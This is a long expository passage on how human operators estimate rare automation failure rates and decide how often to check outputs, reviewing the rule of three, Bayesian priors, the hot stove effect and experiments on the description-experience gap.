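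The upper bound is a demanding standard, though some might prefer it because it seems to need no prior. If the machine is wrong once in 2,000 outputs, which is below the threshold, only 22% of operators will get through 3,000 checks without finding an error. The rest will have to check more outputs to bring the bound down.

The bound also depends on the prior if we read it as a statement about which rates are likely. Jovanovic and Levy worked out a Bayesian version in 1997 using a uniform prior, which they regarded as the most conservative choice for the purpose. They found that p has a 95% chance of being below about 3/(n + 1), almost exactly the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues replied that other supposedly neutral priors give much lower figures, such as about 1.9/n for the Jeffreys prior. They also argued that no such prior is believable when failures are rare, because by symmetry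 each puts half its probability on error rates above 50%.

Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that expresses what people already know, and illustrate it with a medical case from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes organs visible in X-ray images, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with a mean of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their estimate is 0.022% and their upper bound is 0.11%.

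The estimate has fallen to a seventh of its starting value on weak evidence. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. The estimate fell this far because of the shape of the prior. The two stated judgments sound moderate, but the distribution fitted to them gives a probability of about two-thirds that the risk is below one in a million, and nothing in the example suggests that anyone believed this. When the data contain no failures, details of the prior that nobody thought about can determine the answer, although Winkler and colleagues are right that an honest prior is better than pretending to know nothing.

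The stronger an operator's prior belief about the failure rate, the less new experience changes it. Suppose one operator's prior is worth one fault in 500 hours of earlier experience, and another's is worth one in 50,000. After 900 hours without a fault, the first operator's estimate is 1 in 1,400 hours and the second's is 1 in 50,900. Their best intervals between checks are 1.7 hours and 10 hours, and these would still differ widely after another year without a fault. Pooled records from many users might show which prior was right, but neither operator can find out from 900 hours alone.

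The authors also had a personal reason for preferring the mean to the upper bound. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that she had the disorder is less than 2% if the rule-of-three bound is used as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% if the mean of the posterior, 1 in 14,000, is used. A cautiously high estimate of the test's error rate makes a serious disease look less likely. An operator who hears an alarm for the first time in years faces the same calculation, and overstating the rate of false alarms makes a real failure look less likely.

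### Why past hours are imperfect evidence about the next one

The rule of three assumes that every hour carries the same risk. Suppose that 850 of the operator's 900 faultless hours were steady running and 50 were start-ups, when the equipment is under more strain. For start-ups alone, the upper bound is 3/50, or about one fault in 17 hours. At that rate the best interval is 11 minutes, rather than the 47 minutes calculated from the whole record. If the plant updates its software or starts using a new kind of raw material in the next hour, the operator may have no directly relevant hours.

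Engineers can sometimes argue that new conditions do not matter because they leave the cause of the faults unchanged. That argument depends on knowing how the machine works, which a count of failures does not show. The failure rate may also change over time as parts wear out or maintenance improves. If it does, even a long record collected under constant conditions will be partly out of date.

The outputs must also be independent. Suppose a dispensing machine makes mistakes mainly when someone loads the wrong drug, which spoils a whole batch of 50 bottles. A pharmacist who has checked 1,000 correct bottles from 20 batches has only 20 independent observations of loading, so the upper bound from Browne's version of the rule is about 14% per batch. Checking one bottle per batch would have provided the same evidence about loading with a fiftieth of the effort. All 1,000 checks count as evidence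 about filling mistakes that affect one bottle at a time.

### Counting only the errors that somebody looks for

An operator can count a one-off error only if someone checks the output. Suppose a pharmacist has supervised 1,000 outputs, checked 5% of them at random and found no errors. Only the 50 checked outputs provide evidence about the error rate, so its upper bound is 5.8%, rather than the 0.3% it would be if all 1,000 had been checked and found correct. At this rate of checking, the machine has to produce 60,000 outputs before the pharmacist has checked the 3,000 needed to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

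The mistake is easy to make because both records look alike to the person who has them. If the machine is wrong once in 500 outputs, twice the threshold rate, it will make two errors in 1,000 outputs on average, but a pharmacist who checks 50 of those outputs has a 90% chance of finding no errors.

Outside information, such as complaints, can lower the bound. If one wrong bottle in ten leads to a complaint that reaches the pharmacist, each unchecked bottle without a complaint counts as a tenth of a check. The 950 unchecked bottles then count as 95 checks, and the bound falls from 5.8% to about 2%. But the pharmacist needs to know what share of errors leads to complaints, and that share is hard to learn for the same reason as the error rate. Imperfect checks need a similar correction: a pharmacist who notices only half of the wrongly filled bottles has to check 6,000 to reach the bound that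 3,000 perfect checks would give.

Persistent faults are much easier to count because they remain until the next check. An operator who checks every 10 hours will find nearly the same faults as one who checks every hour, but on average four and a half hours later, so both learn about the failure rate at almost the same speed. A malfunction that stays visible for only a minute falls between the two cases. Someone who looks every ten minutes sees a tenth of such malfunctions, so 900 hours on duty provide only 90 hours of evidence.

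### Beliefs that prevent their own correction

When an operator sees errors only by checking, a mistaken belief about the machine can keep the operator from getting the evidence that would correct it. Denrell and March studied a general form of this problem, known as the hot stove effect. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove, or on a cold one.

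Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this pattern follows from ordinary learning, even in people who do not dislike risk. People repeat choices that have gone well and drop those that have gone badly. They therefore keep choosing an option they overrate and discover their mistake, but they avoid an option they underrate, so their mistaken impression of it stays. This biases them against new options and against risky ones, which often disappoint early.

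Among operators who learn a machine's error rate by checking its outputs, unjustified trust lasts longer than unjustified suspicion, because those who underestimate the value of checking stop collecting evidence. Suppose operators start with the Jeffreys prior and stop checking after 499 correct outputs in a row, when their estimated error rate falls to the threshold. If the true error rate is 1 in 500, 37% of them will see such a run and stop. Each then loses 1 unit per output on average, compared with checking everything, and has no reason to start again unless an error comes to light in some other way. Operators who overestimate the error rate keep checking and gradually discover that the machine is better than they thought.

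The bias reverses if the operator switches the automation off after a failure. Suppose a system fails once in 5,000 hours. About 8 operators in 1,000 will see a failure in their first 40 hours. If they do the task by hand from then on, their record will stay at one failure in at most 40 hours, however reliable the system is. Anyone studying an operator's trust in a machine therefore needs to know which of the operator's actions provide evidence about its failure rate and which prevent the operator from getting more.

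Such a bias can arise even if an operator only checks less often. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the argument to people who sample an option less when they think it inferior but do not abandon it. A pharmacist who goes from checking every bottle to checking one in twenty is in this position, because evidence that could correct an overly favorable impression now arrives a twentieth as fast.

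Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because people give options that seem bad more chances. It also makes them persist longer with options that really are bad. A pharmacist who checks 3,000 bottles before drawing any conclusion is less likely to be misled by early luck, but spends more time checking when the machine is excellent.

People may also misremember how much evidence they have. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) studied decisions in which participants learned the outcome only in some cases. They found that participants partly reconstructed what they remembered from their general knowledge of the task. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) tested this idea in three further experiments, using a model in which people judge a new case by its resemblance to remembered ones. The results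 supported the view that people store a case without feedback as if it had ended the way they thought most likely.

If operators do the same, they remember a bottle that nobody checked as a correct one. The pharmacist who checked 50 of 1,000 bottles will then feel as confident as someone who checked them all, and will treat an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate as if it were 0.3%.

Elwin and colleagues did not find that selective feedback made people's decisions worse, which seems to count against this worry. For many decisions, filling in the expected outcome is harmless because the expectation is usually right. If a machine errs once in 500 outputs, a pharmacist who assumes that an unchecked bottle is correct will be right 998 times in 1,000. But telling whether the error rate is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 depends on the errors, which are the cases this assumption gets wrong. The experiments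 show how people remember missing outcomes, but not how well they estimate failure rates this low.

*Living and Learning* (2012) gives more direct evidence that selective experience can preserve a false belief. In its two experiments, participants acted as recruiters and learned how suitable an applicant was only if they hired that person. Some began with incorrect beliefs about which applicants would do well. When their task was to perform well, they hired fewer people and kept those beliefs. When their task was to learn, they hired more people, saw a more representative sample and corrected the beliefs. Participants also treated rejected applicants as if they had proved unsuitable, so those who hired fewer people came to believe that there were fewer suitable applicants.

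Employers usually ask operators to perform rather than to learn. An operator who trusts the machine and has other work will check few outputs, just as a recruiter under pressure to choose well hires few applicants. The recruiters who corrected their beliefs had a reason to look at cases they would otherwise have skipped. Operators have no such reason when a benchmark counts a check as useful only if it catches an error.

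For one-off errors, this makes the benchmark circular. An analyst needs the error rate to say how many outputs the operator should check, but the operator can learn the rate only by checking outputs, and how many are worth checking for that purpose depends on what the rate might be. If a machine is wrong once in 2,000 outputs, the true-rate benchmark prescribes no checks. An operator who followed it from the first day would have no evidence that it was right. An operator who checked 3,000 outputs to find out would spend 3,000 units to prevent an average loss of 1,500 units, and by Moray's definition would be sceptical the whole time.

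## How do people treat rare events they have learned about from experience?

The calculations in the previous section assume an operator who draws the right conclusions from the evidence. Psychologists have studied how people use such evidence, mostly by asking volunteers to choose between gambles. Some of these gambles resemble the choice between checking an output and leaving it unchecked, because the participant can either accept a small, certain loss or take a small chance of a much larger one.

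*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) begins with a medical example. Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. A doctor can look up the same figure, but may also have vaccinated a great many children without seeing a seizure. The parents and the doctor may then disagree about the vaccine even though they agree on the seizure rate. Psychologists use the term "description–experience gap" for this difference between choices made from stated probabilities and choices made from observed outcomes.

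### Three ways to present a gamble

Experimenters who use the description method tell participants each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. A participant might read that one option gives 4 points with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, and that the other always gives 3 points. Participants choose once and usually don't find out what would have happened.

In the sampling method, the participant sees two unlabeled buttons. Each click shows an outcome drawn from a hidden gamble, but the participant doesn't win or lose anything yet. The participant clicks as often as they like and then makes a single choice for real money.

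In the feedback method, the participant chooses between the buttons repeatedly, often hundreds of times, with no free practice. Every click earns or loses money and also provides information. With partial feedback, participants see only the outcome of the button they pressed, while full feedback also shows them what the other button would have paid.

An operator's work most resembles the feedback method, since every decision to check or not has consequences. But a participant who takes the gamble sees the result at once, while an operator who leaves an output unchecked usually never learns whether it was wrong.

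### What people chose

In *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) had participants choose repeatedly, with feedback, between an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3. Participants chose the gamble 63% of the time. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same options in words in 1979, only 20% of people chose it. The rare event here is winning nothing, and giving it less weight makes the gamble more attractive.

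Four more of their problems, which Barron and Yechiam (2009) reproduce in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, help to rule out the simpler explanation that people like to gamble when they face losses and play safe when they face gains. Over 400 rounds, participants took a 10% chance of losing 32 points over a certain loss of 3 in 60% of their choices, but took a 10% chance of winning 32 over a certain gain of 3 in only 28%. The pattern reversed when the probability was 90%. Participants took a 90% chance of winning 10 over a certain gain of 9 in 56% of their choices, and a 90% chance of losing 10 over a certain loss of 9 in 37%. In all four problems they underweighted the rarer outcome, choosing as if its probability was lower than 10%.

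Hertwig and his colleagues wanted to know whether this came from making repeated choices or from experience itself, so they used the sampling method. Of 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, half read descriptions of the options and the other half sampled them by pressing buttons. Each student worked on three of six problems, so every percentage in the table comes from only 25 people.

| Option with the higher average value | Alternative | Chose the first option after reading a description | Chose it after sampling |
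|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction that underweighting predicts. Five of the six differences were statistically significant.

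The choice most like monitoring is between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Most students who read the probabilities chose the certain loss, while most of those who sampled the outcomes chose the gamble.

### How large is the gap?

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined the original data from 80 data sets that used the sampling method. In these, 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices from experience. Another 2,208 people made about 31,000 choices from descriptions.

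People who had sampled outcomes chose as if they underweighted the rare event 9.7 percentage points more often than people who had read descriptions. A second measure of the gap uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people act as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are. Its predictions were right 13.4 percentage points less often for people who had sampled than for people who had read descriptions.

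Both figures are far below the original 36 points, partly because they mix two kinds of problem. The gap was 20.2 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 when both were gambles, and only 28% of the pooled choices included a certain option. Two gambles can each contain a rare event, and if people underweight both, the effects may cancel out. An operator knows roughly how much effort a check will take, so 20.2 points is probably the better guide to monitoring.

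In problems where one option had a guaranteed outcome, the gap was also larger when the rare event was rarer. It could therefore be even larger for automation that rarely fails. But the rarest event in the original six problems had a probability of 2.5%, while an operator may have to decide whether a machine is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, or 0.1% of the time.

### Samples that miss the rare event

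Many people act as if a rare event will not happen because they have never seen it. If an event has a probability of 5% and people each look at five cases, about 77% of them (0.95^5) will never see it. The other 23% will see it at least once, so to them it will seem to have a probability of at least 20%.

Averaged over everyone, the observed frequency is still exactly 5%. But when samples are small, most people never see the event, and a few see it far more than 5% of the time. An experimenter who counts choices will therefore find that most people behave as if the event were less likely than it is.

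Participants in these experiments took very few samples. In the 2004 experiment, they drew a median of 15 times per problem across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the pooled data, the median was 14 draws when one option's outcome was certain. If people divide these equally between the options, they draw seven times from the gamble, and 70% of them will never see an event that has a 5% probability. They would need 59 draws from the gamble to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

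A small sample can also make a difficult choice look easy. The certain loss of 3 points and the 10% chance of losing 32 differ by only 0.2 points on average. After seven draws without a loss, the gamble seems to be better by 3 points. Those seven draws are compatible with a loss probability as high as 34% under Browne's version of the rule of three, but participants mostly acted on what they had seen. According to Wulff and colleagues, 89% of choices favored the button with the better observed average when people had not yet seen every possible outcome, compared with 66% when they had. People can choose this way without estimating any probability, by remembering which button has given better results.

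The 2004 results show the effect of luck. Of the 25 students who sampled the loss gamble, twelve saw the loss of 32 less often than expected, and all twelve took the gamble. The other thirteen saw it at least as often as expected, and only six of them took the gamble. The remaining seven accepted the certain loss of 3 points. They made up 54% of the thirteen, not far from the 64% who accepted the certain loss after reading the probabilities.

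### Does sampling error explain everything?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that small samples explained almost the whole gap. They illustrated this with a choice between a button with a 2.5% chance of paying 32 points and one with a 25% chance of paying 3. If 100 people press each button eight times, about 82 will never see the 32 points. About 73 will see only the second button pay, and we do not need a new theory of risk to explain why they choose it.

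Fox and Hadar pointed out that errors can arise at three stages. The outcomes people see may not match the true probability, they may misjudge how often they saw each outcome, and they may give the judged probability too much or too little weight when they choose. Hertwig and colleagues had called for a separate theory of decisions from experience, which would be necessary only if people weighted probabilities learned from experience differently from those learned from a description.

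To find out, Fox and Hadar took the data from 2004 and replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each participant had seen. Prospect theory, which had seemed to fail for most choices, now predicted most of them correctly. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University, whom they asked to estimate the probabilities. The estimates had a median correlation of 0.97 with the frequencies the students had seen, and a typical error of 6 percentage points. Prospect theory predicted 63% of choices from the estimates, compared with 40% from the true probabilities.

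This is good evidence that sampling error matters a great deal, but other factors may matter too. A coin toss would predict half the choices in such an experiment, so 63% leaves much unexplained. And an error of 6 percentage points is small when an event has a probability of 80%, but more than twice the probability itself when that is 2.5%.

If Fox and Hadar were right, the gap should almost disappear when people see enough outcomes. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, first repeated the original experiment with 44 psychology students in Basel. The students drew a median of 11 times and in half the trials never saw the rare event. Their choices differed by 27 points from those of a group given descriptions. Another group, offered ten times the payments, drew a median of 33 times, and the gap fell to 13 points. When the researchers required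 a large number of draws, the gap was 14.8 points. Larger samples therefore removed about half of the gap.

Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) eliminated sampling error. Their participants drew every outcome from a fixed set without replacement, so everyone saw each outcome exactly as often as its probability implied. Other researchers matched the evidence by describing to one person the frequencies that another had sampled. Wulff and colleagues collected the results.

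| Method of reducing or removing sampling error | Gap that remained, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher payments, which led people to sample more | 13 |
| A large, fixed number of draws (three experiments) | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 |
| A large, fixed number of draws without replacement (two experiments) | 18.7 and 22.7 |
| A computer that steered the draws toward the true probabilities (two experiments) | 26.1 and 4.1 |
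| Descriptions based on another person's sample (two experiments) | 4.8 and 10 |
| Only trials in which the sample matched the true probabilities | 3.5 |

The results vary widely. The highest and lowest figures in the table, 26.1 and 3.5, come from the same experiment by Camilleri and Newell, and the lower one counts only the trials in which people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicts. The low figures for descriptions based on another person's sample are hard to interpret, because some of those descriptions made the choice trivial. If the first person had never seen the 32, the second read that the button paid 0 for certain, and both people chose the other button.

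The weighted average of these results is 14.8 points. Most of the experiments that fixed the number of draws offered a certain option, so this average is better compared with the 20.2-point gap for choices of that kind than with the overall gap of 9.7, which includes many choices between two gambles. The comparison suggests that about three-quarters of the gap remained with better samples, but it is rough because the experiments used different problems.

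Wulff and colleagues also examined 3,681 trials in which people who had sampled freely happened to see frequencies within a tenth of the true probabilities. The gap remained in these trials, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough such trials to analyze separately. The researchers concluded that small samples were the largest single cause of the gap but not the only one.

### Do experienced people underweight the event, or do readers overweight it?

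The remaining gap between the two groups could arise because people who read a probability give it too much weight, while people who have seen the outcomes give it about the right weight. In that case, an operator who had learned from seeing outcomes would check often enough.

In *Description- versus experience-based choice* (2011), Camilleri and Newell compared all the methods directly. They divided 120 psychology students into four groups. One read descriptions, one drew 100 free samples before choosing, and two made 100 choices for money, one with partial feedback and the other with full feedback. In every experience group, the frequencies people saw differed from the true probabilities by a median of 3 percentage points or less.

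The researchers then counted how many students ended up preferring the option that looks better to someone who underweights rare events. The share was 37.5% in the description group, 51.9% with free sampling, 76.3% with partial feedback and 75% with full feedback. The students who sampled freely gave rare events less weight than the description group did, but there was no clear sign that they gave them too little. Only the students who had made repeated choices for money clearly underweighted rare events.

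Other attempts to measure how people weight rare events after free sampling have also given mixed results. A review by Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses that found underweighting and 14 that found overweighting, with a few others in between or inconclusive. The analyses used very different procedures and formulas, so some disagreement is unsurprising. But anyone who cites the description–experience gap as proof that people who learn from experience underweight rare events should say which method produced the evidence.

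The groups that made repeated choices are more relevant to operators. Camilleri and Newell suggested that people in this position tend to repeat their last choice whatever its outcome. In one problem, students with partial feedback also took fewer risks than those with full feedback, a sign of the hot stove effect. For operators who learn about errors only by checking, the same effect favors taking risks.

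Even when people have read the probabilities beforehand, they seem to soon discount a rare loss. Erev's 2024 review, *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, considers a choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same for both. People who read the description at first lean toward the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they prefer the gamble. Erev says they behave as if they believe that "it won't happen to me". Over five rounds, the gamble will produce no loss for 77% of them.

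### Recent outcomes and a few remembered ones

If people give more weight to recent outcomes, they will usually give too little weight to rare events, because those events usually haven't happened recently. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each participant's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, and the first half predicted only 59%. Later researchers disagreed about whether this effect, called recency, was real. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found it, nine found no effect of order, and two found that early draws mattered more.

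Their pooled data suggest why, because recency appeared when participants chose when to stop drawing but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People who can stop whenever they like may stop just after an outcome that settles their choice. Their last few draws will then agree with that choice, even if they gave every draw the same weight. Stopping in this way cannot by itself produce underweighting. The matter isn't quite settled, because Camilleri and Newell fixed the number of draws at 100 and still found that the last ten predicted choices better than the first ten (63% versus 49%).

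People may also rely on a handful of remembered cases even when they have seen hundreds. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) defended this idea, which explains how someone with plenty of evidence can act as if they had very little. Suppose a pharmacist has worked for years with a machine that fills one bottle in 500 wrongly. With the costs used so far, they should check every bottle. But if they think of ten past bottles each time and check only if one of those was wrong, they will skip 98% of the checks, because all ten will have been correct. Even if they recalled 100 bottles each time, they would skip 82%.

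More experience does not help this pharmacist, because they judge the machine by the few cases they recall. Relying on such small samples is harmless if the machine's error rate is below the threshold for checking, so proof that an operator does so would not show that the operator checks too little.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which calls underweighting one of the most robust findings about decisions from experience, also summarizes an odd pattern that Plonsky and his colleagues found in the rounds after a rare event. People respond less and less to the event until about three rounds after it. Their response then grows, as if they thought another was due, and peaks about 12 to 15 rounds after the event before fading again. If operators behave this way, researchers who measure their checking just after a failure will get a different result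 from those who measure it a dozen outputs later.

### Asking people for an estimate

Barron and Yechiam's experiments suggest that operators' own estimates of how often the automation fails will not work as a benchmark for their checking, because people's estimates and choices can be wrong in opposite directions.

In the first experiment, 24 students made 100 choices between two buttons. Pressing one always lost 3 points, and pressing the other lost 20 points with a probability of 15%, so both lost 3 on average. The students saw the outcomes of both buttons every time. In the second half, they also estimated the probability of the 20-point loss in the next round.

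The students' estimates averaged 27%, while the loss had occurred in about 16% of rounds so far. If the probability had been 27%, the gamble would have lost an average of 5.4 points a round, so the students should have preferred to lose 3, but they took the gamble in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the probability of the loss but chose as if it were less likely than it was.

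To test whether the students had gambled only to avoid a certain loss, Barron and Yechiam had 40 more students make 400 choices each. For half of them, every outcome was a loss. The other half faced the same gamble with 4 points added to each outcome, so they could only gain. Both groups took the gamble about 80% of the time, and on average they estimated the probability of the 15% event at 22%. In a further experiment with 20 students, the rare event was a large gain. These students avoided the gamble in 77% of the later rounds, even though they also overestimated the event's probability. The idea that people underweight rare events can explain all these results more easily than a taste for risk can.

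The estimates may have been too high because rare events are memorable. Random error could have the same effect, since an estimate of a small probability can be too high by much more than it can be too low. Fox and Hadar's students, who sampled first and estimated once, were much more accurate, so people may not always overestimate. We could not infer from even accurate estimates how much weight people give them when they choose.

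A recent loss also affected estimates and choices differently. In the first experiment, the students took the gamble in 77% of rounds after a round without a loss but in only 56% after a loss, as if the danger had risen. Yet they judged another loss less likely at that moment, with an average estimate of 18% compared with 28% at other times.

Barron and Yechiam found the same contradiction outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2002, they asked 85 Israeli students about the suicide bombings of the previous two years. On a five-point scale, students rated their caution at 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 on the day after a day without one. Other students rated the chance of a new attack at 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day without one. All of them answered from memory. Attacks had in fact been nearly twice as common on days that followed an attack, although the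 difference could have been due to chance. If the difference was real, it made sense to be more cautious after an attack, even though students thought a new one was less likely then.

Estimates were still related to choices. Among the 40 students in the second experiment, those who thought the rare bad outcome was more likely gambled less, with a correlation of −0.48. An employer could probably use such estimates to identify which operators worry most about failures, but not to judge whether any of them checks often enough.

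This makes it harder to base a benchmark on the failure rate an operator perceives. Suppose an operator says that silent faults occur once in 500 hours but checks every 10 hours. With the usual costs, that interval is best for a rate of one fault in 50,000 hours. The operator is complacent if judged by the rate they state, but eutactic if judged by the rate their behavior implies, which is 100 times lower. The implied rate also depends on how much other work each check displaces, not only on what the operator believes. If a check displaces 4 units of work instead of 1, the same interval implies one fault in 12,500 hours.

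## Do people underweight rare failures when they check automation?

If operators treat a skipped check like the gambles in these experiments, those who have learned about failures from experience will check too seldom. People may see checking as prudent, which could protect them from this bias, but experiments on checking decisions suggest that such prudence disappears within a few rounds. The bias is harder to show in people who supervise automation, because an operator who checks less over time may have good reasons.

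### Checking when the risk is one in ten

Some early evidence came from a 2006 paper on car radios by Yechiam, Erev and Barron. They reported that most Israeli buyers chose a radio with a detachable front panel. The radio is useless to a thief without the panel. In the first weeks, most owners removed the panel when they left the car, but after a year they did so much less often. They had apparently chosen this type of radio because they feared theft, then acted as if the risk had fallen. But a year without a theft is evidence that thefts are uncommon, so the decline alone does not show that owners underweighted the risk.

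Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, studied checking in the laboratory, where they could set the risk. In their first study, 48 participants made 100 decisions modeled on accepting a short online contract that occasionally hides a charge. Accepting without checking gained 2 points in 90% of rounds and lost 11 in the rest. Checking first gained 1 point or lost 1. The researchers did not tell participants these payoffs or probabilities, but after every round showed them how many points each choice would have earned.

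In the terms used for one-off errors, participants lost 1 point for each check and 11 for each missed charge. Checking was therefore worthwhile when the risk exceeded 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The actual risk was 10%, so the best policy was to check every time. In the first round 71% of participants checked, but only 54% did in the second and 23% in the third. The average over all 100 rounds was 41%.

Two rounds are far too few to justify such a fall. After two rounds without a hidden charge, the uniform prior gives an estimated risk of 1 in 4 and the Jeffreys prior 1 in 6, both well above the threshold. But participants did not know that there were any hidden charges, so a check looked like a wasted point to anyone who had not yet met one. An operator knows what a check is for and might not give up so quickly.

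The next two studies reversed the payoffs, so that checking was usually the better choice but slightly worse on average. One simulated a driver deciding whether to look at incoming messages. Checking gained 1 point in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest, while ignoring the message earned 0 points. In the other, participants could look for a better deal at the risk of losing an outstanding one. Participants in both studies checked in 64% of rounds. Underweighting the rare outcome can explain why people checked too little in the first study and too much in these two, whereas a general reluctance to check cannot.

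Roth and his colleagues reproduced these results fairly well with a model in which people rely on small samples of past rounds. The simulated participant chooses at random in the first round. In each later round, it recalls between one and nine past rounds and picks the option that would have paid better in those rounds. In the contract study, it therefore checks only if at least one of the recalled rounds contained a hidden charge. The model predicts checking in 34% of rounds in the first study and 64% in the others.

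### How much of the shortfall is underweighting?

The difference between 41% and 100% should not all be treated as bias, because participants had little to gain from checking. Checking was better by an average of only a tenth of a point per round, and a point was worth about half a US cent. Over the whole session, a participant who never checked would have earned about five cents less, on average, than one who always did.

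The evidence was also often misleading. If the charges arrived independently, about 45% of participants would have seen nine or fewer in 100 rounds, and for them never checking would have paid better up to that point. Someone who remembered every outcome and always chose the option with the better average so far would have checked in a little over half of the rounds in this study and a little under half in the other two.

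By this standard, participants were 10 to 20 percentage points too likely to choose the option that usually paid better. The bias was consistent but much smaller than the comparison with perfect knowledge suggests. It also varied widely between people. The number of past rounds that best explained a participant's choices in the first study ranged from one to at least 55, and half of the participants checked in 35% of rounds or fewer.

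The bias could be much larger for rare failures, because a handful of remembered cases will almost never include a failure. But the experiments tested only risks of 10%. Participants also learned after every round whether a check would have helped, while an operator usually learns this only by checking. Roth and colleagues point out that real feedback is often incomplete and that the benefit of a check may depend on how long ago the last one was.

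### Cheaper checks and more rewarding checks

If people skip checks mainly to save effort, making checks easier should lead them to check more. Roth and his colleagues tested this with 40 participants and a gamble that won 10 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise lost 1. Participants could take the gamble, decline it for 0 points, or give up points to find out first whether it would succeed. Checking used up half a point on average and was the best policy, but participants checked in only 17.7% of rounds.

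The researchers then made checking more rewarding in two ways that were worth the same on average. Cutting the cost of a check by 80% raised the checking rate to 27.3%. Keeping the original cost but giving a bonus of 0.4 points for every check raised the rate to 60%. The bonus worked better because it made checking the best choice in 75% of rounds. Without it, checking was never the best choice in any round, because a participant could have saved the cost of the check by guessing correctly about the long shot.

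This result is evidence against effort as the main explanation, at least when a small payment stands in for effort. An operator supervising reliable automation is in the same position as the participants without a bonus, because nearly every check finds nothing and seems wasted in hindsight. However, the experiments did not include real tedium. In the first three studies, a round took three clicks whether or not the participant checked.

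Information about a safeguard can also lose its effect as people gain experience. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) had participants operate a simulated system for 20 periods of ten rounds each. Participants could pay to update the system, in some cases at a fixed price of 10 points, and so remove the risk of a security failure that cost 100. Those who knew that automatic updates existed made fewer updates by hand, but this difference disappeared with experience. Telling operators how reliable a system is might likewise stop affecting their behavior once they have used it for a while.

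### Expecting a failure without having seen one

An experiment in simulated air traffic control suggests that descriptions of reliability can still matter when people have not yet seen a failure. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) gave some participants automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft but missed one. Instructions told participants how reliable to expect the automation to be, and for some this changed during the task. The failure came when participants expected either high or low reliability.

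Participants were better at noticing the failure when they expected low reliability. They had seen no earlier mistakes in either case, so the instructions must have made the difference. People can evidently use a description of when failures are likely, even when their own experience hasn't confirmed it. This seems sensible, because a faultless record under good conditions is weak evidence of how the automation will perform under bad ones.

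Trust was higher when participants expected high reliability, and it rose over time before the failure. Participants may have been underweighting rare failures, or they may have been responding reasonably to a growing record of correct performance. No group had to learn the same level of reliability from observed failures, so the experiment cannot show whether people give a failure rate less weight when they learn it from experience.

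The study provides some evidence about competing tasks. Automation reduced the workload that participants reported, but they did no better on the tasks that remained manual, and they felt more disengaged. If they had checked the automation less in order to concentrate on those tasks, their performance on them should have improved. Perhaps they were already doing them as well as they could. If not, much of the attention that automation freed was not put to good use, and a benchmark should not treat the missed checks as justified by the demands of other tasks.

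### How people revise an estimate of reliability

In three experiments published in 2022, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues asked people directly to estimate how reliable an automated aid was. Participants classified ships on a display and then saw the aid's recommendation, which they could accept or reject. After each decision, they learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning in most conditions.

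Researchers later compared eight models of learning with the estimates of 240 participants. The simplest successful model was the delta rule, in which a person revises an estimate by a fixed fraction of the latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α is between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives recent outcomes more weight. If the estimate is 90% and α is 0.05, one error lowers the estimate to 85.5%.

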